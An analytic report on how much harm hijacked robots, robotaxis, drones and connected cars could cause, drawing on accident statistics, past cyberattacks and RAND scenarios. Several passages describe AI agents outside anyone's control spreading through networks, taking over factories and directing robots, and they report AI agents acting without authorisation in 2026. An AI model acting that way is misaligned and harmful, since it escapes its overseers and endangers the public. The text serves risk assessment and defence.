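Robotaxi fleets are still small. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. A hijacker who controlled 4,000 cars would have to kill three people for every four cars to cause 3,000 deaths, but only one for every 80 cars to cause 50. InsideEVs, an electric-car news site, has reported a plan for 20,000 Waymo cars by the end of 2027.

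A hijacker would currently have less speed to exploit in a Waymo car than before. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that the company suspended motorway driving across the country in November 2026, after California had banned its cars from the state's freeways. Waymo did this because of incidents such as cars driving into closed lanes, not because of a security flaw, and it could reverse the decision. Over 18 months in California, nearly half of Waymo's miles were also driven without a passenger, which reduces the risk to people inside the car but not to those outside it.

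Ordinary connected cars are far more numerous. Consumer Watchdog counted about 50 million in the United States in 2019, roughly a fifth of all cars in use, and expected at least two-thirds of new cars to be connected by 2022. Americans have bought about 15 million new vehicles a year since then. Even allowing for scrapped cars, there are now probably more than 100 million connected vehicles, by rough extrapolation. Many companies make them, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

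Rules on vehicle cybersecurity vary by country. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to assess the risk of attacks, protect their vehicles and monitor them for new threats. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. China's mandatory standard, GB 44495, took effect for new models in January 2026. China also suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide after the Wuhan outage. In the United States, NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, although the agency can order a recall for a safety defect. According to Gioino, the country still had no federal law on the safety of self-driving cars in May 2026, only a draft bill.

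In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of new passenger vehicles with certain connectivity or self-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Neither ban covers vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so heavy lorries and most buses are exempt.

A 2025 test of a Chinese bus gave one of the clearest examples of the concern behind the American rule. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, found that the bus's maker, Yutong, had remote access to its battery and power controls for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus, but not drive it remotely. Many non-Chinese vehicles also accept remote updates, and the flaws in the Jeep, the Leaf and Subaru's service did not involve Chinese software. The rule may keep a hostile government from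 using a supplier's own access, but it won't stop an outsider from exploiting a flaw in a permitted car.

New rules also take a long time to change the cars on the road. Consumer Watchdog estimated that if every carmaker immediately began redesigning its cars to isolate the brakes from the internet, half the vehicles in use would have the new design after about 18 years.

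## Explosives, hazardous sites and computer networks

A hijacked robot might do far more harm than its weight and motors alone would allow. It could carry a bomb or a gun, disturb dangerous material at the site where it works, or give an intruder a way into its owner's computers. Most of the harm would then come from something other than the robot, so the risk from an insecure robot depends on how much it adds to what the attacker already has.

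### RAND's port scenario

One of the worst cases that Vermeer and colleagues describe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by a hostile state or an AI system that nobody controls. Hijacked robots, driverless vehicles and drones bring explosives to industrial sites around the ports, while other vehicles block roads and railways. The attack would disrupt a third of the country's container-shipping capacity and put the million people who live or work nearby at risk from blast, fire or chemicals. The paper doesn't estimate how many of them would die.

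Insecure robots are only one of the things this attack requires. The attacker also needs a flaw that many robots share and artificial general intelligence to coordinate the machines. Driverless vehicles, including locomotives, would have to be common in the area, and the authorities would have to be slow to regain control. AI may well improve enough by 2030 to do the planning. Most importantly, though, somebody would still have to obtain the explosives and get them onto the machines, and Vermeer and colleagues don't explain how.

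Vermeer and colleagues make more cautious claims about lesser attackers. In their table of threats, an individual could cause at most one mass-casualty event, while organised groups could cause several. They also think that existing security practices, if properly applied, could deal with the risks from robots in most settings.

### Whether an attacker would need to hijack anything

The main objection to scenarios like this one is that an attacker who already has explosives can buy a drone to carry them. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, lists more than a dozen cases in which extremists and armed groups used drones or planned to, and doesn't describe a hijacked drone in any of them. Hamas, for example, used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In 2018, attackers tried and failed to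 kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two drones carrying explosives.

Getting a drone is also one of the easier steps. The Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025) found that terrorists in Europe had not yet adopted drones, although Islamic State had reportedly carried out more than 100 drone attacks in Iraq in a single month. The report's explanations for the lack of adoption in Europe include cost, the difficulty of turning a drone into a reliable weapon, and fear that buying parts or practising would attract the authorities' attention. Hijacking somebody else's drone would save money and avoid a suspicious purchase, but the attacker would still have to arm it.

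The finding dates from August 2025, and interest has grown since. According to Paterson and Khalil, the authorities foiled a jihadist plot in October 2025 to attack Belgian politicians with a drone carrying a bomb. The next month, Australian police arrested seven people who had explosives and a drone fitted with a bomb. These cases suggest that armed drones have become a more serious danger, but they don't show that poor drone security contributes to it.

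Still, a hijacked machine could offer an attacker some things that a bought one doesn't, starting with anonymity. If the machine belongs to somebody else, investigators may begin with the wrong person. Vermeer and colleagues expect hijacking to let individuals commit crimes with less risk of injury or identification. That is plausible, but attackers can often stay anonymous without hijacking anything. Paterson and Khalil cite some 350 drone intrusions at American military installations in 2024, and report that the authorities could not identify the operators after weeks of investigation. An attacker could also hire somebody. Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* quotes a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, that mentions drone pilots selling their services online.

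A hijacker might also get far more machines than a terrorist group could afford to buy. DJI alone has about 70% of the world market for consumer drones, so a flaw in its products could affect a very large number of drones. But each drone meant to explode needs its own bomb, and somebody has to attach it, so an attacker with 10,000 hijacked drones and five bombs could arm only five of them. The supply of explosives therefore limits N × f in the toll formula. The limit would loosen if robots could fetch and load explosives themselves, which is why the RAND scenario depends so heavily on advanced AI and skilful hands. Hijacking large numbers of machines is more useful for harm that needs no explosives, such as blocking roads.

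The reply is most convincing for machines that are already in place. A robot that works inside a guarded site doesn't have to get past the fence, and nobody is surprised to see it there. Vermeer and colleagues compare it to an insider, an employee who turns against the organisation. An attacker would still have to get explosives past the guards, though, unless the robot handles something dangerous in its work. A capable attacker can also bring its own machines. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian forces hid drones in lorries, launched them from deep inside Russia and damaged military installations.

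For a small group that already has explosives, hijacking a robot would mainly help it avoid detection and would add little destructive power. Hijacking drones could become more useful to attackers if governments made drones much harder to buy and fly anonymously.

Some robots already carry weapons, so a hijacker wouldn't have to supply any. Recorded Future describes a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun, and reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. An American gun maker exhibited a Vision 60 robot dog with a rifle on its back in 2021. The flaws that INCIBE found in the Vision 60 would be much more dangerous in an armed version, though INCIBE doesn't say whether they affect one. A hijacked robot with a gun could kill several people. There are few such machines, and most operate on battlefields or military bases, so they could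 hardly kill thousands of civilians at present. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning civilian robots from carrying weapons, which would keep the number of armed robots low.

### The pager explosions in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attack looks like a fleet compromise because the attackers set off many devices together while people were carrying them. The casualty figures below come from Lebanon's health minister, as reported in Al-Monitor's *Lebanon device blasts* (2024).

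| Devices | Killed | Wounded | Killed per 100 wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagers, 17 September | 12 | 2,323 | 0.5 |
| Walkie-talkies, 18 September | 25 | 608 | 4.1 |
| Both | 37 | 2,931 | 1.3 |

Other counts differ somewhat. International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2024) gives 32 killed and more than 3,250 injured.

The 2024 pager blasts in Lebanon came from explosive devices hidden inside the pagers, according to Amnesty International's *Lebanon pager attacks*, and not from a way of making ordinary pagers explode. International IDEA says the pagers and walkie-talkies were manipulated before they were distributed to people with alleged links to Hezbollah. The encyclopedia article *2024 Lebanon pager explosions* reports that those responsible set up shell companies to hide their involvement. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged his country's role about two months after the attacks,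 according to L'Orient Today's *Abiad*.

The explosives therefore came through the supply chain, and better software in the pagers would not have removed them. A state could tamper with robots in the same way if it controlled a factory or intercepted a shipment, even if the robots had no security flaws. The case is a reason to inspect hardware and check suppliers, but it isn't evidence that hackers can turn ordinary connected machines into bombs.

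The death rate was also lower than one might expect. The encyclopedia article cites a Lebanese security source who told Sky News that Hezbollah had ordered 5,000 devices. If all of them exploded on the first day, about one person died for every 420 pagers, and at that rate 3,000 deaths would require 1.25 million pagers. The true rate was higher if fewer exploded, and attackers who wanted to kill as many bystanders as possible might have achieved a different rate. Even so, most of the people the pagers hurt survived, although the devices contained explosives and were close to somebody's body.

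### Robots at hazardous sites

A robot at a nuclear or chemical site might not need explosives to cause serious harm, because the site already contains dangerous material. Operators often use robots at these sites to keep people away from the danger. At Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, robot dogs help with decommissioning so that workers receive less radiation. At chemical plants and refineries, walking and wheeled robots read gauges and look for leaks. In hospitals, surgeons operate with robotic arms, and wheeled robots deliver medicines, meals and linen.

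A site's own protections determine whether a hijacked robot could cause a disaster there, and they usually don't rely on the robot working as intended. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system is separate from its everyday controls and has several independent channels, so one failure doesn't disable it. American rules require nuclear power plant operators to protect their safety and security systems against cyberattack. Many plants use one-way connections that let data out of the most important networks but no commands in. A robot dog carrying a camera past a pump normally has no connection to the pump's controls.

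A site under decommissioning may have no working reactor to shut down. The main danger is the radioactive material left behind, and thick walls, sealed containers and filtered ventilation protect against it. A hijacked robot could damage equipment, spread contamination in the area where it is used or film the layout. Recorded Future mentions Sellafield's robots only as an example of where such machines are now used, and doesn't report a flaw in them.

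Chemical plants have separate safety systems, with their own sensors and controllers, that close valves or stop a process when pressure or temperature gets too high. Mechanical relief valves work without a computer. Robots that operate where flammable gas may be present also need certified hardware that won't ignite it, and an attacker can't remove a sealed casing through software. But intruders can still reach a separate safety system without needing a robot. In 2017, they reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's computer network, though the controllers shut the plant down and nobody was hurt.

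In medicine, each robot usually has only one patient within reach. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington interfered with the commands sent to the Raven II, an experimental surgical robot that a surgeon operates from a distance. In ordinary robotic surgery, the surgeon is in the room and staff stand beside the patient, so they can stop the machine and continue by hand. This protects the patient less well against one sudden movement at a critical moment. Delivery robots don't operate on patients, but they have access to much more of the building. In 2022, the security company Cynerio reported flaws in the TUG, a hospital delivery robot, that could have let an attacker steer it, disrupt deliveries of medicine and interfere with its use of doors and lifts. Its maker, Aethon, released fixes. Such an attack would probably cause delays, and occasionally harm a patient who needed a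 medicine urgently.

Drones can reach hazardous sites from outside. Paterson and Khalil count at least 57 drone incursions at two dozen American nuclear sites between 2015 and 2019. Geofencing software is meant to keep drones out of such sites, but users can disable it. In November 2025 DJI announced that it would replace its hard limits with warnings that pilots can ignore.

Vermeer and colleagues propose keep-out zones around vulnerable sites and would require mobile robots to carry receivers that respond to a keep-away signal. Such a receiver would prevent accidents, but it would not stop a hijacker who could switch it off from the robot's main computer. To work against an attack, it would have to be as hard to override as an independent stop. Keeping robots out altogether is a simpler way to protect the most sensitive places. Vermeer and colleagues recommend this for military command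 centres, and would exclude even robots as simple as vacuum cleaners.

### A way into a computer network

An intruder can also use a robot on an organisation's network to reach other computers. The intruder might then steal documents, encrypt files for ransom or interfere with machinery, all without making the robot move.

*Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined this possibility with a Unitree G1. The researchers first recorded the data that the robot sent to outside servers, and Recorded Future later relayed their findings. Over ten minutes in September 2025, they captured reports on the robot's battery, its orientation, the torque and temperature of its joints, and the programs running on it. The robot also had internal channels for sound, video and maps of its surroundings. The researchers write that their limited inspection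 could not confirm that sound or video left the robot, though some retellings say it did.

In a second experiment, the researchers installed an AI agent for security testing on the robot's own computer. The agent listed the robot's network connections, looked for weaknesses and drew up possible attacks on Unitree's cloud service. It also tried to log in anonymously, but the service rejected the attempt. They had prepared another attempt using the robot's own credentials but held it back for ethical reasons.

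This shows that a humanoid's computer is powerful enough to run an attack tool, and that the maker's servers give the robot more access than they would give an unknown device. It doesn't show a break-in to anything beyond the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that a G1 could move from system to system inside an "air-gapped" facility, one whose network has no outside connection, but they didn't demonstrate it. The lead author's company, Alias Robotics, makes the AI agent, and the paper concludes that robots need AI-powered defences. The researchers also call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which is worrying because other robots are probably less secure.

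Intruders can already use printers, cameras, routers and office computers to get into a network, and most organisations have many more of these than robots. Recorded Future's analysts comment that robots may be reachable in unexpected ways, "just like any other Internet of Things (IoT) device". Their example is Unitree's older Go1 robot dog, in which researchers found an undocumented remote-access service that could let outsiders locate the machines online and view their cameras. Owners who had kept the default password also risked losing full control of the robot.

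Experiments with AI-driven malware have also started with simpler machines. Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* describes tests in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observed small AI models copying themselves across cheap television boxes and smart ovens. Giuseppe Serio of Upstream, which sells security for connected vehicles, told the site that the models were slow and the test conditions were simplified. He expects AI to make it easier for malware to adapt to different kinds of device, possibly including robots and cars. If so, infections might spread between robots and household appliances in either direction.

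A robot has some advantages for an intruder. It may carry cameras, microphones and several radios, and it can move them to places a printer can't reach. Its owner may monitor it less closely than a laptop, and its maker may take longer to fix flaws.

In an ordinary office, a robot's mobility is of little use to an intruder, who may need only one badly protected camera to get in. Neither Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nor Recorded Future compares how often intruders get in through robots and through other devices, so there is little basis for calling robots the better entry point in general. A robot is probably most useful to an intruder at a site that bans phones and personal laptops but lets robots in.

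The usual defence is the same for a robot as for a printer. Recorded Future advises owners to put robots on a separate part of the network and watch for unexpected connections to outside servers. If an owner doesn't do this and an intruder uses a robot to reach the main systems of a hospital or power company, the harm depends on those systems and their backups. The intruder could have done the same harm through an infected laptop.

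## What past attacks and accidents show

Robots have killed people in accidents since at least 1979, and attackers have used computers to sabotage machinery for decades. The view that insecure robots will mainly cause injury and property damage rests largely on how few deaths these accidents and attacks have caused.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths over 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne, who works for NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, searched the national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. For comparison, accidents and violence at work killed 5,070 people in the United States in 2024, according to government figures in the National Demolition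 Association's *For Your Information* (2026).

Most of the 41 deaths involved traditional factory robots. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and in 32 cases it made direct contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 1984, before the study period, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck them. Another victim was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again.

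Layne thinks his search missed some deaths because some descriptions were short and he didn't search for terms such as "manipulator". EHS Today, a workplace-safety magazine, reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The two counts may differ because there is no agreed definition of a robot. Even the higher count averages fewer than three deaths a year.

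In South Korea, industrial robots killed 26 workers from 2014 to 2024, according to labour ministry figures in Segye Ilbo's *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다*. About 90% of the fatal accidents involved somebody getting caught or crushed. About 60% happened during repairs, inspections or preparation, and in most of those nobody had stopped the robot first. In one case in 2023, a robot at a produce-packing centre mistook a man for a box and crushed him in its gripper. The newspaper also gives death rates from a Korean government agency's study, converted here to deaths per million robots:

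| Country | Deaths per million industrial robots per year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 |
| United States | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 |
| Germany | 2 |

About 5 million industrial robots are now in use, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). At these rates, they would kill 10 to 30 people a year. This estimate is rough because China, which installs more robots than any other country, isn't in the table.

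Injuries are much more common than deaths, and most are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. Six people were left permanently unable to work, and one claim was for a death. The number of claims per year fell by 51% over the period, which the researchers attribute partly to better safety standards.

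The Ohio figures probably understate the number of deaths, because the state's insurance scheme covers only about two-thirds of workers and some employers insure themselves. Layne counted six deaths in Ohio over a partly overlapping period, and found that most deaths nationally occurred at large employers. Records limited to serious accidents show worse outcomes. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports 355 casualties from industrial robots in South Korea between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. Sanders and colleagues, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied 77 robot accidents from American reports of severe injuries and singled out finger amputations as an injury to prevent.

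A hijacker could try to reproduce the typical fatal accident by starting an arm while somebody is working on it. This may take little once a safeguard is disabled, as a recent death shows. In April 2025, a robot arm pinned Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian account based on Detroit News reporting, says his widow's lawsuit alleges that somebody used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism electronically, which let Adams work on a machine while the arm beside it could still move. Another worker had reported two days earlier that the system moved in its test mode. The machine's supplier blames Stellantis's working practices, and nothing in the account suggests that a hacker was involved.

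The accident record supports a low value of x for industrial arms, since nobody is inside the enclosure most of the time. It is a poorer guide to d, because accident rates measure how often robots kill people when nobody intends harm and colleagues usually try to stop the machine. An attacker could choose the moment, switch off warnings and keep the arm moving.

### Malicious hijackings

Most of the robot hijackings that have made the news were researchers' demonstrations, but a few were real attacks. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2024 that strangers had taken over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several American cities that May. Attackers shouted racist abuse at a Minnesota family through one robot's speaker and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles. Nobody reported an injury. Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", in which attackers try passwords stolen from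 other websites. Security researchers had separately found flaws in the company's robots, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a demonstration in which two of those researchers used Bluetooth to turn on the cameras and microphones.

An older attack affected far more machines, and more dangerous ones. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The dealer had fitted the cars with remote immobilisers to use against customers who missed payments. Some drivers missed work or had their cars towed. The attacker reached all these cars through one shared service, but the harm was limited to loss of use because the device could only stop a car from starting, not cut the engine of one already on the road.

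No well-documented case has come to light of an attacker killing or seriously injuring someone by hijacking a robot, car or civilian drone. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid security, reported in August 2025 that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids. That finding doesn't cover other kinds of robot or rule out small or secret attacks. Recorded Future's *The Future of Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes espionage against robotics companies, including state-linked malware that was probably meant to steal designs. It also mentions a humanoid that "turned on its human handlers" in May 2025, but doesn't attribute this to a hacker.

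Some deaths recorded as accidents could have been caused by hijacked robots. Layne searched for types of robot, not signs of intrusion, and the descriptions in the Ohio claims are only one to three sentences long. If an attacker made an arm move during a repair, investigators might conclude that someone had forgotten to lock off the power. Such errors could hide a few deaths, but they are very unlikely to hide a simultaneous attack on thousands of machines.

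The most likely exception is in war, where armies use false satellite-navigation signals to send enemy drones off course, and some of those drones may have come down on people. Signal interference has also contributed to at least one death outside combat. In May 2012, an unmanned helicopter in Incheon, South Korea, lost its GPS signal during a period of North Korean jamming and crashed into its control vehicle, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. This was not a hijack, because jamming blocks a signal without giving the attacker control.

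### Cyberattacks with physical effects

Attackers have more often caused physical effects through factories, power grids and railways than through robots. The table below lists the best-known cases and includes only publicly known casualties.

| Attack | Physical effect | Known deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Łódź trams, Poland, 2008 | A teenager switched the points with a modified remote control and derailed four trams | About 12 injured |
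| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Malware damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | None |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | None |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | None |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down | None |

Stuxnet comes closest to an attack on robots, because it changed how motors moved. The malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz. It made the rotors spin too fast or too slowly while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably tested the code on similar equipment. They wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without being noticed, and killing people would have drawn attention.

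In Ukraine, intruders took over the computers of three electricity distributors in 2015 and opened circuit breakers while the staff watched. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the power by hand. The 2016 attack used malware that could operate the switches itself, and it caused a one-hour blackout. Some analysts think it was also meant to disable protective equipment and cause lasting damage, which it failed to do.

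Triton, the malware used to attack the Saudi plant's safety controllers, is the most worrying of these cases because those controllers are the industrial equivalent of an independent stop. The controllers apparently shut the plant down only because the intruders made a mistake. If the intruders had disabled them unnoticed, a later fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Nobody has established whether the intruders intended that, but luck seems to be part of the reason there were no casualties.

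The deaths most plausibly linked to cyberattacks have come from ransomware in hospitals. In September 2020 an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced an ambulance to take a 78-year-old woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, but prosecutors concluded they couldn't show that the delay had killed her. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

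Individual cases like these are hard to prove, so researchers have also compared death rates. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance. But a study of WannaCry, a worm that disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts in May 2017, found no measurable increase in deaths. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide in a few days, so an attack can spread very widely without a large death toll, at least when the infected computers can't move.

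### Thomas Rid's argument

The political scientist Thomas Rid gave the best-known explanation for this record in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an article he expanded into a book in 2013. Following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he defined an act of war as one that is violent, a means to an end and political in purpose. Rid argued that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions, and that political cyberattacks are better understood as sabotage, espionage or subversion. When he wrote, he knew of no cyberattack that had killed anybody.

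Rid also argues that this follows from the nature of computer code, which has no explosive charge or physical force and so can hurt people only through a machine it controls. An attacker has to find a dangerous machine, learn how it works and make it fail in a particular way, usually without being able to practise on the real target. Jon Lindsay similarly thought Stuxnet showed how much expertise and preparation serious sabotage requires. Erik Gartzke argued that attackers also often have little reason to launch a very destructive cyberattack, because cyberattacks rarely achieve anything lasting unless the attacker follows them up with other kinds of force.

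John Stone replied that an act of war doesn't have to be lethal, because armies also use force to destroy things. This is a fair objection to Rid's definition of war, but it doesn't affect the number of deaths. More relevantly, the software-security specialist Gary McGraw replied that modern societies depend on badly secured systems and that cyberwar is inevitable unless engineers build security into them. More than a decade after that prediction, the record still contains few deaths, though Triton shows that attackers have come close to a much worse result.

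Robots weaken one part of Rid's argument. Code still needs a machine to do harm, but a hijacked car is already fast enough and a humanoid has hands, so the attacker no longer has to work out how to hurt people with a pump or a circuit breaker. Attackers may also need less expertise than before, as the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 suggest. The point about motive is stronger. Governments and criminals have had access for years to computers that control dangerous equipment, and most have used it to spy, demand money or cause disruption. But Gartzke's reasoning applies only to attackers who want something that a massacre wouldn't give them, which is not true of every terrorist.

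### What an empty record proves

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how common something could be if it has never happened. Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a death. The probability of no deaths at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

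The rule of three approximates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For example, if 5 million industrial robots worked for a year and no hacker killed anybody with one, the annual probability of such a death would be at most about 3 in 5 million per robot, or 0.6 per million, treating each robot as a separate trial. This is well below the accident rates in the table of countries. If the same number of robots worked for another year, we would expect at most about three deaths from hacking.

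That calculation strongly supports the injury-and-property view only if robots fail independently, and in a fleet attack they fail together. If one flaw gives an attacker control of 500,000 robot arms, a year without an attack is closer to one piece of evidence that the flaw is harmless than to 500,000 separate pieces.

A better calculation would count fleets. Suppose there are 20 large fleets, and none has suffered a mass-casualty attack in five years. That makes 100 fleet-years, so the annual probability for each fleet could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the chance of an attack on at least one of the 20 in the next year would be:

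1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

The numbers of fleets and years are invented, and 46% is an upper limit, so the true probability could be close to zero. Still, the quiet period that seemed to rule out more than about three deaths a year rules out very little here. Even 100 fleet-years may be too generous, because fleets that share software or a cloud provider aren't independent. The calculation also puts no limit on how many people an attack would kill.

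The rule also assumes that p stays the same, but the number and type of robots are changing. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, and the IFR expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 by 2029, according to Black Engineer's *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage*. It would be fairly easy to allow for more of the same robots, but harder to allow for a shift towards robots that move among the public, because nearly all the accident data come from factories. Suresh and colleagues found that 87% of the Ohio claims involved robots with a fixed base, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that more than 95% of 369 robot accidents in South Korea occurred in manufacturing.

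There has been little time to learn from humanoid robots. Even if all 13,000 shipped in 2025 had worked for a full year without a hacker killing anybody, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as one such death per 4,300 robots per year. For the 250,000 humanoids forecast for 2030, that would mean up to about 58 deaths a year, even if every robot failed independently.

An attack also differs from a random fault because the attacker chooses when to act. Someone who has found a flaw may wait until more robots have it, or may not want to hurt anybody. Anybody with a working login could presumably have misused the Texas immobilisers from the day the dealer installed them, but they caused no mass disruption until a former employee with a grudge logged in.

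## AI systems and states as attackers

The former employee who disabled the Texas cars needed only a colleague's login. An attacker would usually need far more skill to kill many people with hijacked machines. Most people with that skill work for governments, security companies or criminal gangs, which rarely have anything to gain from a massacre. Terrorists who might want a massacre have seldom shown that skill. AI could do the expert work for them. It might also attack without anyone's orders, as AI agents did several times in 2026.

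### RAND's argument

Vermeer and colleagues note that the robots AI might one day control, including self-driving cars and drones, far outnumber the American federal workforce, even counting soldiers. Many of these machines share software, so an attacker could reach many of them through one flaw. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such flaws easier to find and exploit at scale. It could then direct the captured machines, which would carry out orders with some judgement instead of following a fixed script. Until the authorities regained control, an enemy would have something like an insurgent army already inside the country.

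The first two steps already hold for some machines, as the Yarbo and Shark cases show. The rest depends on the AI. Vermeer and colleagues set out what different attackers might do with AGI and robots:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |
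| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

Every row assumes AGI, so the table is a poor guide to what a lone attacker could do with weaker tools. It also gives no probabilities or death tolls. The paper, published in September 2025, notes that experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

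A humanoid would need something close to AGI to load explosives or search a building for victims, whereas a hijacked car may need only a command to accelerate. The need for AGI therefore makes the port scenario remote, but it doesn't rule out a simpler attack using cars.

Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices would be enough in most settings. That depends on makers applying them properly, and Yarbo's shared root password shows that some don't. Applying them properly could prevent much of the danger.

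The paper first calls for robots that fail safely and meet minimum security requirements, backed by liability laws, safety standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities. Vermeer and colleagues' suggestions include keeping AGI out of the software that controls a robot's movements, accepting wireless commands only from authorised controllers, and installing updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. They also want makers to leave out any strength, speed or computing power that a robot doesn't need for its job.

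Building robots without unnecessary strength is probably the most dependable of these measures, because a hijacker can't add strength through software. The charging-station rule would prevent anyone from reprogramming a robot mid-job, but if an attacker had poisoned the maker's update, the robots would download it the next time they charged. Vermeer and colleagues would also require an encrypted link through which authorised people could take control of a robot in trouble. If many robots shared one key, an attacker could use that link to compromise the fleet. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all such restrictions have economic costs and that bans would be hard to enforce.

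### The "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND also ran four exercises in 2025 to explore how the American government might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Fifty people took part, about a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In each two-hour session, they played the president's senior national security advisers.

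In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

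The players found it hard to choose a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and try to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. That would be hard to combine with the response to a rogue AI, for which they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly.

All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the makers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. These doubts matter for the toll formula because they suggest that the length of an attack would depend mostly on the makers and owners. If an attacker locked the maker out, owners might have to stop their machines one by one.

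The exercises tested the players' decisions, not whether such an attack could happen. RAND's designers assumed the flaws and the rogue AI and chose the figure of 26 deaths. Still, they presented a national emergency with fewer deaths than the 50-person threshold in the state laws.

### Can AI find the flaws?

AI systems can already find serious flaws in robots, at least with some human help. In *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined three consumer robots with an AI tool they had already run on a Unitree G1. They gave the tool only the product names, but human operators guided the work and stepped in for safety reasons.

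| Robot | Flaws found | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii robot mower | 9 | Send commands to any of 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Send motor commands from nearby without logging in |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Move it from nearby without logging in, and possibly turn off the suction that holds it to the glass |

The researchers put the total time at about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. At that pace, one AI agent working around the clock could examine roughly 300 products in a month, if somebody bought the robots and supervised the work. This could weaken one of the main protections against a very large attack, which is that a single flaw usually affects only one maker's machines. An attacker who had found a separate flaw in each of 50 makers' products could strike them all on the same day.

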